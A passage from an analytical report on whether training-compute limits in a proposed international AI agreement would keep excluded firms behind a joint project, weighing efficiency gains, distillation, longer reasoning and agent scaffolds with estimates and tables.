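Open-weight developers have kept pace partly by enlarging their training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2 in July 2025 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5 six months later. Shen reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4, according to scaling01. If Moonshot activated the same share of the parameters and used as much data as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, training Kimi K3 took nearly 2 × 10^25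 FLOP. This is a guess, because either assumption could be well off.

The newsletter Interconnects called Kimi K3 the closest that open models had come to the frontier since R1. It pointed out that DeepSeek got there with R1 by adopting a new kind of model very quickly, while Moonshot did so with Kimi K3 by scaling up and refining what every leading company was already doing. An excluded firm could still do what DeepSeek did, but a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would rule out a model like Kimi K3, which by the guess above used almost 20 times that much compute. A threshold of 10^27 FLOP would let Moonshot make its next training run about 50 times as large as Kimi K3's.

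Once a firm reached the limit, its gap would widen for as long as the joint project kept enlarging its own runs. If the firm matched the project's improvements in method, then

yearly growth of the gap = 12 months × share of the project's progress that comes from larger runs.

If that share is one half, the firm would make six months' worth of the project's progress in a year. A four-month gap would grow to 10 months after one year and 22 months after three. The true share depends on how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability.

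Some improvements don't need a larger base model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Improvements like these would make the gap grow more slowly, but they would help less if the rules counted post-training toward the limit.

Secrecy would also widen the gap. Today a method spreads when researchers change jobs, publish papers or work out how a rival's product behaves. MAGIC's rules on contracts and disclosure would stop much of this. The project could still read everything that excluded firms published, so copying would mostly benefit the project, which would already be ahead. Ho adds that the companies with the most computing power can run more AI systems to speed up their own research. A joint project could do this on a larger scale than any single company, using models that nobody else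 had.

If the project sold its best models to everyone, excluded firms could keep distilling from them, with or without permission. If it served only selected customers, the excluded firms would lose the several-fold saving that Ho attributes to distillation. If that saving were fivefold, losing it would be like lowering the limit from 10^24 FLOP to 2 × 10^23. Firms could still distill from the strong open-weight models that already exist, but those would fall further behind the project's models every year.

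A slow or cautious project would have the opposite effect. The original GPT-4, roughly MAGIC's proposed starting point, scores 126 on the ECI, while the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6. A project that began at GPT-4's level today would therefore be well behind models anyone can download. A project that started from the current frontier and then paused would give excluded firms time to catch up, even if they progressed slowly.

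During such a pause, the gap in months could be misleading. Suppose the project had been gaining 2 points a month and stops with a lead of 8 points, or four months, while an excluded firm gains 1 point a month. Four months later the lead is down to 4 points, but the gap has grown to six months, because the firm has only reached the level the project passed two months before the pause. After eight months the two are level. Epoch AI's method would then give a gap of zero, because it uses the latest date on which the leader was no better. Raschka's method would give eight months, because it uses the first date on which a closed model reached the score.

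## How much ability fits below a fixed limit

An excluded firm that had reached its compute limit could still improve its models, because better methods and data keep reducing the training compute that a given ability requires. At least one model from early 2026 was probably trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MAGIC and the MIRI draft, and still scored about as well as a leading closed model of the previous summer. Whether firms could keep doing this depends on how fast the compute requirement falls and whether it would fall as fast without larger models to learn from.

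### Models that may already comply

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B came out in February 2026 with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. In Epoch AI's data, the model's hosted version has an ECI of 144.9, with a plausible range of 141.0 to 151.4. Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's flagship in August 2025, has an ECI of 144.7.

Epoch AI lists no training compute for the Qwen model. Alibaba trained the previous generation, Qwen3, on about 36 trillion tokens, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). If it used the same amount again, the run took

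6 × (3 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The token count is an assumption, but the run would have needed about 55 trillion tokens to pass 10^24 FLOP, more than the 45 trillion DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash. Post-training could add another 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP before the total exceeded the limit.

The table compares this model and two earlier ones below 10^24 FLOP with the best closed model on sale when each came out.

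| Date | Model below 10^24 FLOP | ECI | Best closed model | ECI | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2-70B | 113 | GPT-4 | 126 | 13 |
| June 2024 | Gemma 2 9B | 120 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 10 |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (hosted) | 145 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 157 | 12 |

The gap hardly changed, even though the leaders' training runs grew and the limit did not. This suggests that developers below the limit could have stayed about 12 points behind the frontier, but three pairs of models are thin evidence, and all three small models came from companies that could also train much larger ones. The Qwen model was 11 months behind, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its score in March 2025. Kimi K2.5, which used about nine times as much computing, was less than six months behind when it came out in January 2026.

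A Russian model is better documented. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the internet company Yandex, describes an open-weight model with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. Yandex trained it from scratch on about 18 trillion tokens, which took 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP by the standard formula. That is a third of the limit, and renting H100s for that much computation would cost about $670,000.

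Yandex compared its model with the base version of DeepSeek's V4-Flash, which took nearly eight times as much computing to train. The Yandex model was ahead on 14 of 20 tests, behind on five and level on one. Twelve of the tests were in Russian, many of them written by Yandex, and the company had chosen its training data with Russian users in mind. On the eight English tests, its model was ahead on three and behind on four. It was furthest behind on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, scoring 79.0% against 89.4%. Yandex also tested its model after a final stage of training on reasoning, which helps with mathematics and programming. The result is still impressive for the computing used, and it suggests that a firm under a low limit could do particularly well in a language or field that larger developers neglect.

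Results from late 2026 are less encouraging. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026) reports that the Chinese model scored 11 on the company's Intelligence Index, ahead of Meta's much larger Muse Glimmer at 6. MiniCPM5 has 2.77 billion active parameters and would need 60 trillion training tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP, so it probably complies with the limit. But Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the index that autumn. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 20. It is a looped transformer, which sends each token through the same layers more than once, so the standard formula would understate its training compute.

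These small models probably understate what fits below the limit, because their developers kept them small to make them cheap to run. Epoch AI found in 2025 that recent open-weight models had trained on 20 times more data per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends. That rule, from 2022, gives the split between model size and data that produces the best model for a fixed amount of training compute. An excluded firm would have reason to train a larger model on less data per parameter. It could train a model with 10 billion active parameters on 16 trillion tokens for 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, though each answer would cost about three times as much as one from a 3-billion-parameter model.

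Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that match the best from 6 to 12 months earlier, though it warned that developers tend to tune small models for benchmarks. Many models that fit on such a card would still exceed a training limit of 10^24 FLOP. Gemma 3 27B took 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train because it uses all its parameters for every token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, also fits on the card but took only about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Its July 2025 version scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, level with OpenAI's o1 from the previous December.

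### What small models owe to larger ones

A model's training compute normally excludes the compute developers used on other models that helped to train it, and the excluded amount can be large. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia improved a small model, Lightning, by training it for a trillion tokens to match the probabilities of a larger model, Nemotron 3 Super, for the 128 most likely next tokens. Nemotron 3 Super has 12 billion active parameters, so its own pre-training would have passed 10^24 FLOP after 14 trillion tokens, fewer than Yandex used.

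In distillation, running the teacher model can take more computing than training the student. Running a teacher with 12 billion active parameters over a trillion tokens takes 2 × (1.2 × 10^10) × 10^12, or 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Training a student with 3 billion active parameters on the same tokens takes 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. A regulator who counted only the student's training would miss more than half the computing used in distillation and all of the computing used to make the teacher.

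It is unclear how much of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's ability came from a teacher model. Yandex's model also had help from other language models, which wrote or rewrote some of its training text. Yandex used models to select data too. Running its best classifier, which had 8 billion parameters, over every document would have taken more than 200,000 chip-hours, nearly as many as the final training run would take on H100s. Yandex cut this more than tenfold by first discarding most documents with filters that needed less compute.

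A teacher can itself fall below the limit. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that students learned something even from teachers weaker than themselves, and that larger teachers did not always produce better students. In one comparison, a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters produced a better student than one with 8 billion. The experiments were small, since training the 8-billion-parameter teacher on 300 billion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. They also tested general pre-training, so the results may not apply to advanced reasoning or agent work.

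Distillation can reproduce an existing ability with less compute, but Epoch AI notes that it does not let a developer reach abilities beyond those of the models it already has. Excluded firms that could learn only from published models might keep reproducing those models' abilities in smaller training runs for some time. After that, they would have to find improvements without a stronger model to learn from.

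### Measuring catch-up progress

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach an ability that some model already has. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then

compute needed after t years = original compute ÷ r^t.

Researchers estimate r in two main ways. They can choose a test score, find the models that reached it with less and less computing, and fit a line through them. Or they can fit a statistical model to many systems, with terms for size, data and date, to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs.

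In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues applied mainly the second approach to language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times. The estimate leaves out post-training, including the reasoning methods that have since produced some of the largest gains. Epoch AI later analyzed ECI scores in a similar way and got about sixfold.

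Aaron Scher, the MIRI draft's lead author, got much higher figures in December 2025. Scher matched the estimated training compute of models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on the Artificial Analysis index, then fitted a separate line for each of a dozen score levels. On the median line, the compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels with better data gave a fall of nearly 60-fold. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

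The individual lines ranged from a twofold fall to a fall of about 30,000-fold, and some were based on two or three models. A critic argued that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had distorted the results because both had used enormous amounts of computing for their level of ability. When Scher removed them, the median stayed at 16 and the average dropped from 57 to 44. The critic accepted that the two models were not responsible for the result, but still thought the method unreliable.

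Wasteful first models are a real problem, however. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scores 139.9 on the ECI with an estimated 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Four weeks later, Grok 3 scored 139.2 with a hundred times as much compute. A line starting from Grok 3 would treat that hundredfold difference as future progress, although DeepSeek had already achieved it. Developers of closed models seldom disclose their training compute, which leaves many efficient starting points out of the data.

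Later models may also owe part of their lead in scores to leaked questions or to tuning for the benchmark. Reasoning models use far more computing for each answer, so some of the computing apparently saved in training is shifted from the developer to the user. Scher thought this mattered little for catastrophic risk, since a malicious user could usually afford far more computing than a dangerous task requires. The shift would matter more to an excluded firm's customers.

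The cost of using models gives a rough cross-check. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it estimated that better methods cut the price about threefold a year. Scher treated this as a small reason to lower the estimate for training.

Epoch AI reviewed these studies and judged the evidence poor, with plausible values from 1.1 to 300 times a year. The statistical studies may assume that every laboratory has equally good methods on any given date, and Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than one of them found. The review also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, with GPT-3, from 2020. The newer model used about as much training compute and did far better on a test of academic knowledge,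 which implies that the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of two to five each year. Counting all stages of training, the review's best guess is a factor of ten each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

### When GPT-5's ability would fit

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an ECI of 150. Its estimated training compute, 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is 66 times a limit of 10^24, so the time until its ability fits below the limit is

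years = log(66) ÷ log(r).

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until a 66-fold fall | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 3.8 | May 2029 |
| Epoch AI, from ECI scores | 6× | 2.3 | December 2027 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 1.8 | June 2027 |
| Scher, median | 16× | 1.5 | February 2027 |
| Scher, forecast | 20× | 1.4 | December 2026 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60× | 1.0 | August 2026 |

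The starting figure for GPT-5 is speculative, but an error in it would change the dates less than the choice of the rate of progress does. If OpenAI used twice the estimated amount, the wait would be about eight months longer with threefold progress a year and under three months longer with 20-fold progress.

Kimi K2.5 offers a firmer starting point. It scored 148 in January 2026 with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the compute needed for an ability slightly below GPT-5's had fallen about 11-fold within six months. Fitting it under the limit would take another 5.8-fold reduction. At threefold progress a year, that would happen around September 2027, more than a year and a half sooner than in the calculation from GPT-5. At tenfold, it would already have happened in early November 2026.

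The Qwen model allows another check, if its run was as large as assumed. It came exactly a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored three points more with about a fiftieth of the computing, which supports the top of Scher's range. But the May 2025 version of R1 had already matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet using 4 × 10^24 FLOP. From that model to Qwen's, the computing needed fell sixfold in nine months, or about 11-fold a year. The 11-fold rate is the better guide for a firm under a limit, because it starts from a developer that was already trying to use less computing.

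In February 2026 the Qwen model was five points short of GPT-5. Models below the limit had gained about 15 points a year since Gemma 2 9B, and at that pace one would have reached GPT-5's score of 150 around the middle of 2026. The newest small models score low on the Artificial Analysis index, which is a reason for caution, although the index has changed too much to compare them directly with GPT-5. The evidence favors a wait of one to two years rather than nearly four, at least for abilities that benchmarks measure. Recall of obscure facts would probably take longer, since it depends more on a model's size.

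### Gains that depend on scale

All these projections assume, perhaps too optimistically, that progress at a fixed amount of computing would match that of an industry whose training runs kept growing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with old and new methods and found that some improvements save a larger share of the computing in larger runs.

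Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes algorithms that reduce the computing needed by a larger factor in larger training runs. The Transformer replaced an older design, the LSTM, in most language models after 2017. It needed about a sixth of the LSTM's computing for the same result in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and about a twenty-eighth in runs of 10^17 FLOP. The Chinchilla rule did not reduce the computing needed at 10^20 FLOP compared with the previous rule, but reduced it by a factor of ten or more in the largest recent runs.

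Gundlach and colleagues estimated that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with training runs of the sizes the industry actually used. Had training runs stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold. Forethought converts these totals into doubling times of 7 and 13 months, or about 3.3-fold and 1.9-fold growth a year. At the slower rate, it would take six and a half years before a model with GPT-5's ability could be trained with less than 10^24 FLOP.

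That figure is probably too pessimistic for an excluded firm. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is a million times higher than 10^18, so the firm could use the Transformer, mixture of experts and the Chinchilla rule at a scale where they already save a great deal of compute. It would miss only the further savings from larger runs. The experiments also stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to runs a hundred thousand times larger. They measured how well models predict text and did not test data quality or post-training.

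Better data may account for most recent progress. Epoch AI points out that if efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and that the differences in design look far too small to explain such a gain. Developers have meanwhile replaced raw web pages with filtered, rewritten and synthetic text. Models also improved during the year before the review without much growth in training compute, and efficiency gains that appear only in larger training runs can't easily explain that.

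To measure each contribution separately, Yandex trained four versions of its model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each. The average score rose from 63.0 to 67.0 with new data, then to 68.6 after adding a new architecture and to 69.1 after also changing settings such as the learning rate. The new data brought almost two thirds of the gain, though making the changes in a different order might have divided it differently. Some data methods may work better in small training runs. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering useful with little computing power and harmful with a great deal.

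### Research without large experiments

Developers usually test ideas on small models, but the results often do not carry over to the large one. Several of Yandex's methods for rewriting factual text raised scores in short runs, but the gains disappeared when it combined the methods or trained for longer. A dangerous jump in prediction error also did not appear in its smaller models. Its engineers reproduced the jump only when they kept the final model's full width and removed some layers.

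A firm held to 10^24 FLOP would have less trouble with this than one whose training runs keep growing, because it could test ideas at the full size of its final model. Twenty such runs would cost about $41 million in rent, which a large company could afford. The firm could also keep training models of the same size each year instead of solving new engineering problems at each larger scale.

Discovering new training methods is a harder problem for excluded firms. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers works only if the model sometimes succeeds, and Epoch AI thinks reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Once developers showed that it worked on large models, they could transfer the results to much smaller ones. If the next method of this kind first works at 10^26 FLOP, only the joint project could discover it, and excluded firms would have to wait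 until it became public.

Efficiency also helps the leader. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguished an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given ability, from a performance effect, which lets each developer get more from the computing it already has. If an excluded firm published a method that halved the computing needed at 10^24 FLOP and cut it to a fifth at 10^27, the method would help the joint project more than the firm.

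The frontier would keep advancing while the firm caught up with GPT-5. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the leader would gain about 20 points if the firm took 1.4 years to catch up, and about 53 if it took 3.8 years. Actual progress has been faster. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was 24 points above GPT-5.

### How fast the limit would have to fall

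To stop excluded firms from reaching new abilities, regulators would have to lower the limit as fast as training became more efficient. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, the following limits would keep the best legal model at the same level of ability.

| Years after the agreement | Progress of 3× a year | Progress of 10× a year | Progress of 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 5 × 10^22 |
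| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^21 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^20 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 10^19 | 3.1 × 10^17 |

The last row shows the problem with extrapolating the faster rates very far. A run of 3.1 × 10^17 FLOP takes one H100 about 13 minutes, and it is hard to believe any method could produce a model as good as today's best small ones in that time. Progress at a fixed level of ability must slow at some point, but no study has established where.

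Enforcement would become difficult well before then. The MIRI draft would leave clusters of 16 H100s uninspected, and one such cluster could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. A limit lowered to keep pace with progress would reach that level after about four years if progress were threefold a year, two years if it were tenfold and a year and a half if it were 20-fold. From then on, inspectors would have to look for illegal training in ordinary offices and university departments. The MIRI draft, which assumes threefold progress, would ban efficiency research to prevent this. Forethought argues that if most gains depend on scale, a fixed limit would hold for longer and the case for banning research would be weaker.

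Regulators would also have to guess how fast efficiency would improve. If they lowered the limit threefold a year while efficiency improved tenfold, firms would still get the equivalent of a run 3.3 times larger each year. If they lowered it tenfold while efficiency improved threefold, each year's legal models would be worse than the previous year's, and firms would do better to keep using old ones.

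Even a perfectly judged limit would leave an excluded firm with little reason to train new general-purpose models, because they could be no better than the ones it had already published. If a joint project kept advancing, the firm would fall another 12 months behind it every year. The firm could still adapt its old weights to particular fields, or use more computing power on each answer.

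## More computing at the time of use: long reasoning and agent scaffolds

Using more computing for each answer doesn't change a model's parameters, so it doesn't count against a firm's training allowance. Customers can also do this with published weights and rented chips, and can keep getting better results from a model long after its developer has finished its last legal training run.

### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and search

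A language model does about the same amount of computation for every token, so the simplest way to use more computation on a problem is to let the model write more before it answers. The extra text lets the model check its work and try again, as with R1. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so a long chain of reasoning takes a long time no matter how many chips the user has.

Users with many chips can run several attempts at once instead. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

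1 − 0.95^N.

If a model gives the right answer in 5% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one right answer is 64% in 20 attempts and 99.4% in 100, but the user still has to find it. That is easy if a program can test the answers, as it can for much software. Otherwise the user can submit the most common answer, but this fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the same model gives one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, extra attempts only make that answer more likely to be submitted.

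A verifier, a model trained to score attempts, can replace the vote, but it also makes mistakes. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that the failure rate keeps falling with more attempts if the checker is perfect, while the gains from voting or from a verifier tend to level off.

Search applies a verifier to unfinished work. The model writes several possible first steps, the verifier scores them, and the software drops the weakest and extends the rest. This avoids completing attempts that went wrong at the start, although a poor verifier may cause the software to drop a good one.

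### A small model against one 14 times larger

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested whether more computing at the time of use could replace a larger training run. They ran Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Because the ordinary model was bad at correcting and judging its own work, they fine-tuned one version to revise wrong answers and another to score individual steps. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts, and looked for the best method at each level. Using the best method for each level took about a quarter of the computing needed to get the same results with the usual approach of picking the best of many separate attempts.

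They then compared the small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and gave a single answer to each problem. Both had the same total budget for training and use. The larger model costs more to train and to run, so the small one can spend the difference on its answers. If M is the ratio of the two models' sizes, the small model can use this many times its normal computing per answer:

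M + 3 × (training tokens ÷ tokens generated in use) × (M − 1).

The 3 appears because a token takes about three times as much computing in training as in use. Snell and colleagues tried three levels of use, which give the following multiples for M = 14.

| Tokens generated in use, per training token | Computing per answer, as a multiple of the small model's normal amount |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
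| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

With light use, the small model generally did better on easy and medium problems, and sometimes on hard ones. The larger model did better with heavy use or on the hardest problems, where extra computing hardly helped the small model.

An excluded firm would face a different choice, because it could not legally train the larger model. It might therefore use 258 times the normal amount of computing on an answer, even if its model were heavily used, provided a customer would pay for it. But the experiment favors the small model, because the larger one got no extra attempts and the budget left out the computing needed to estimate each problem's difficulty.

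*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a more extreme result with open-weight models. Using similar methods, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 beat Llama 3.1 405B on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Training the larger model took about 38 times the 10^24 FLOP limit, while training the smaller one stayed within it unless Meta used more than about 50 trillion tokens. Both tests consist of mathematics problems with short, definite answers, so the result provides little evidence about whether a small model can replace a large one at other work.

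### A thousand examples of reasoning

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that a model might need little training to use long reasoning. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a closed Google model, Gemini Flash Thinking, write out reasoning for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then chose 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subjects, favoring those with longer reasoning.

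Fine-tuning the open-weight Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. That is about seven chip-hours, or $20 in rent at the November 2026 price. At the speed assumed earlier for a well-run training job, the run used about 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of what the MIRI draft would allow without permission.

The researchers also controlled how long the model reasoned. When the model was about to stop, the software blocked the marker that ends the reasoning and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work. To cut the reasoning short, the software inserted the marker.

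| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1-32B, without length control | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1-32B, with length control | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning. Length control helped the model solve only two more of the 30 AIME problems, and its benefit leveled off after six additions of "Wait". Blocking the end marker too often could send the model into a loop. The original Qwen model still scored lower than the fine-tuned one when it used voting among as many as 64 answers.

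Only 54% of the 1,000 examples had a correct answer, so the model probably learned a way of working through problems more than any new mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason was latent in the pre-trained weights. If so, the method depends on a good base model, and a firm with a weak one could not expect the same gain from $20 of training.

Such a firm might not need a closed model to write the examples. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), s1.1, a later version of s1, replaced Gemini's reasoning examples with ones from DeepSeek's open-weight R1.

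### Reasoning budgets in newer open-weight models

Newer open-weight models also do better when they reason for longer. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They also cite a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that, by repeatedly combining its own attempts into new ones, performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting.

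The best way to use extra computing varies from model to model. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models of 7 billion to 235 billion parameters. No method was best in every case across their four sets of reasoning problems, but with the best method for each type of model, performance kept rising as the amount of computing increased.

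Whether extended reasoning helps also depends on the type of question. *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models* (2026) compared the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B with and without extended reasoning on 20 groups of questions. Reasoning helped in 18 groups but not in the other two, which tested judgment about teaching rather than knowledge of a subject.

The benefit of extra tokens can also level off. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied AI agents that tried to improve another model through further training. Agents that used more tokens got better results on school mathematics and short programs, with each additional point taking an average of 3.7 million tokens in mathematics and 0.9 million in programming. On AIME 2025, about 14 million more tokens brought one extra correct answer, which could have been chance. The agents mostly used the tokens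 to refine their original plan, even when the task needed a different one.

A firm that publishes its weights cannot ensure that customers get the full benefit of long reasoning. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that gpt-oss-120b needed a limit above 32,000 tokens to perform at its best on GPQA Diamond, and several hosting companies set lower limits. When requests reached Amazon's hosting service through an intermediary, the reasoning-effort setting was lost, so low, medium and high effort all gave the same performance. A developer that runs its own closed service can fix such faults itself, without relying on other companies.

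### What a scaffold does

An agent scaffold is software that lets a model work on a task over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 faults in real programs, the scaffold gives the model a description of the fault and a list of tools. The model outputs a command to use a tool, such as one that searches the program's files. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model submits a repair, which the benchmark's tests then check.

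Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved the score of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking on this benchmark by up to 15 percentage points, or 75 of the 500 faults. The score of the closed GPT-5 moved by up to 11 points.

Those differences are fairly typical. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) looked at models that appeared on the SWE-bench leaderboard with at least two scaffolds and found a median gap of 15.6 points between a model's best and worst scores. Part of that gap is noise and later improvement, since repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold varied by a median of 5.4 points.

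A simple scaffold can work almost as well as an elaborate one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent, about 100 lines of code, reached 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5, while OpenHands, a much richer scaffold, reached 77.6%. An excluded firm could write or copy a program like mini-SWE-agent in days.

With some recent models, the choice of scaffold mainly affects how many tokens the model uses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models through 642 software tasks under three scaffolds. One was mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task under mini-SWE-agent but 1.3 million under Pi. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million under all three. The typical failed attempt produced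 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one.

The choice of scaffold can change which model scores higher. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes a case in which adding one search helper reversed the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a different scaffold may solve different tasks without solving more of them. A firm with a reliable way to check results could still benefit by running several scaffolds on each task and keeping whichever result passed.

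### Converting the gain into training compute

It is hard to compare a 15-point gain in software repair with a 7-point gain in mathematics. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit:

compute-equivalent gain = training compute needed to match the improved model without the method ÷ training compute actually used.

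For example, GPT-3.5 with a scaffold called LATS outperformed GPT-4 on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much computing to train as GPT-3.5, so on that test LATS helped more than a tenfold increase in training computing would have. LATS also used about 80 times as much computing per answer.

Suppose an excluded firm has trained a model with 10 billion active parameters on 16 trillion tokens, using just under 10^24 FLOP. A method with a fivefold gain would make it perform like a 5 × 10^24 FLOP model on the tasks where the method works, without changing the training compute counted under the law. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens costs 0.06 cents at DeepSeek's price for V4.1-Flash, a somewhat larger model. If the method needs ten times as many tokens, each answer costs 0.6 cents.

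Training with the extra 4 × 10^24 FLOP would have cost about $8.2 million in rented computing. If the firm had split the increase evenly between model size and training data, the larger model would have about 2.2 times as many parameters, and each answer would cost roughly 0.13 cents. The savings would cover the cost of the extra training after about 1.8 billion answers. A service that gave 100 million answers a day would reach that number in under three weeks, so a limit on training could make popular models much more expensive to run even if it did not make them worse.

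The gains and costs of actual methods vary widely. The last column below applies each multiple to the same 0.06-cent answer.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain, and where | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computing per answer | Cost of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools such as a calculator and search engine (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged | 0.06 cents |
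| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times | 0.6 cents |
| The LATS scaffold | Over 10 on short programs | None | About 80 times | 4.8 cents |
| A verifier choosing among 100 attempts | Over 26 on school mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times | 12 cents |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and most of these figures are lower bounds taken from other researchers' results. The gains also depend on the task. Toolformer brought no significant gain in translation, even though it had a translation tool. A firm today could not add all these gains to a modern model's score, because a reasoning model already works step by step and its published results include much of that benefit.

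*TasteVal* (2026), which measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments in AI research, gives a far smaller estimate. A scaffold that made Claude Opus 5.0 reason for longer cut the experimental computing needed to match its earlier results by a factor of 1.38, but raised the total cost by 53%. The 95% confidence interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the scaffold may have had no benefit. The result isn't directly comparable with the 2023 figures, because it measures computing for experiments instead of pre-training, and Opus 5.0 was already using its maximum reasoning effort. Still, it suggests that adding a scaffold to a model that already reasons well may bring much less than a fivefold gain.

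### Missing knowledge and hard problems

These methods work best when the model already has the knowledge it needs and the difficulty lies in putting it together, because more reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics because its problems are of this kind. In the s1 results, the fine-tuned model scored higher than o1-preview on both mathematics tests but almost 14 points lower on graduate-level science, which requires more specialized knowledge.

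A scaffold with a search engine can supply many such facts, as the tool results for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash showed. It helps less when no document states the knowledge clearly or when the model does not know what to search for. A firm could also connect its model to a customer's private records, which might make a small model more useful to that customer than a larger one without access to them.

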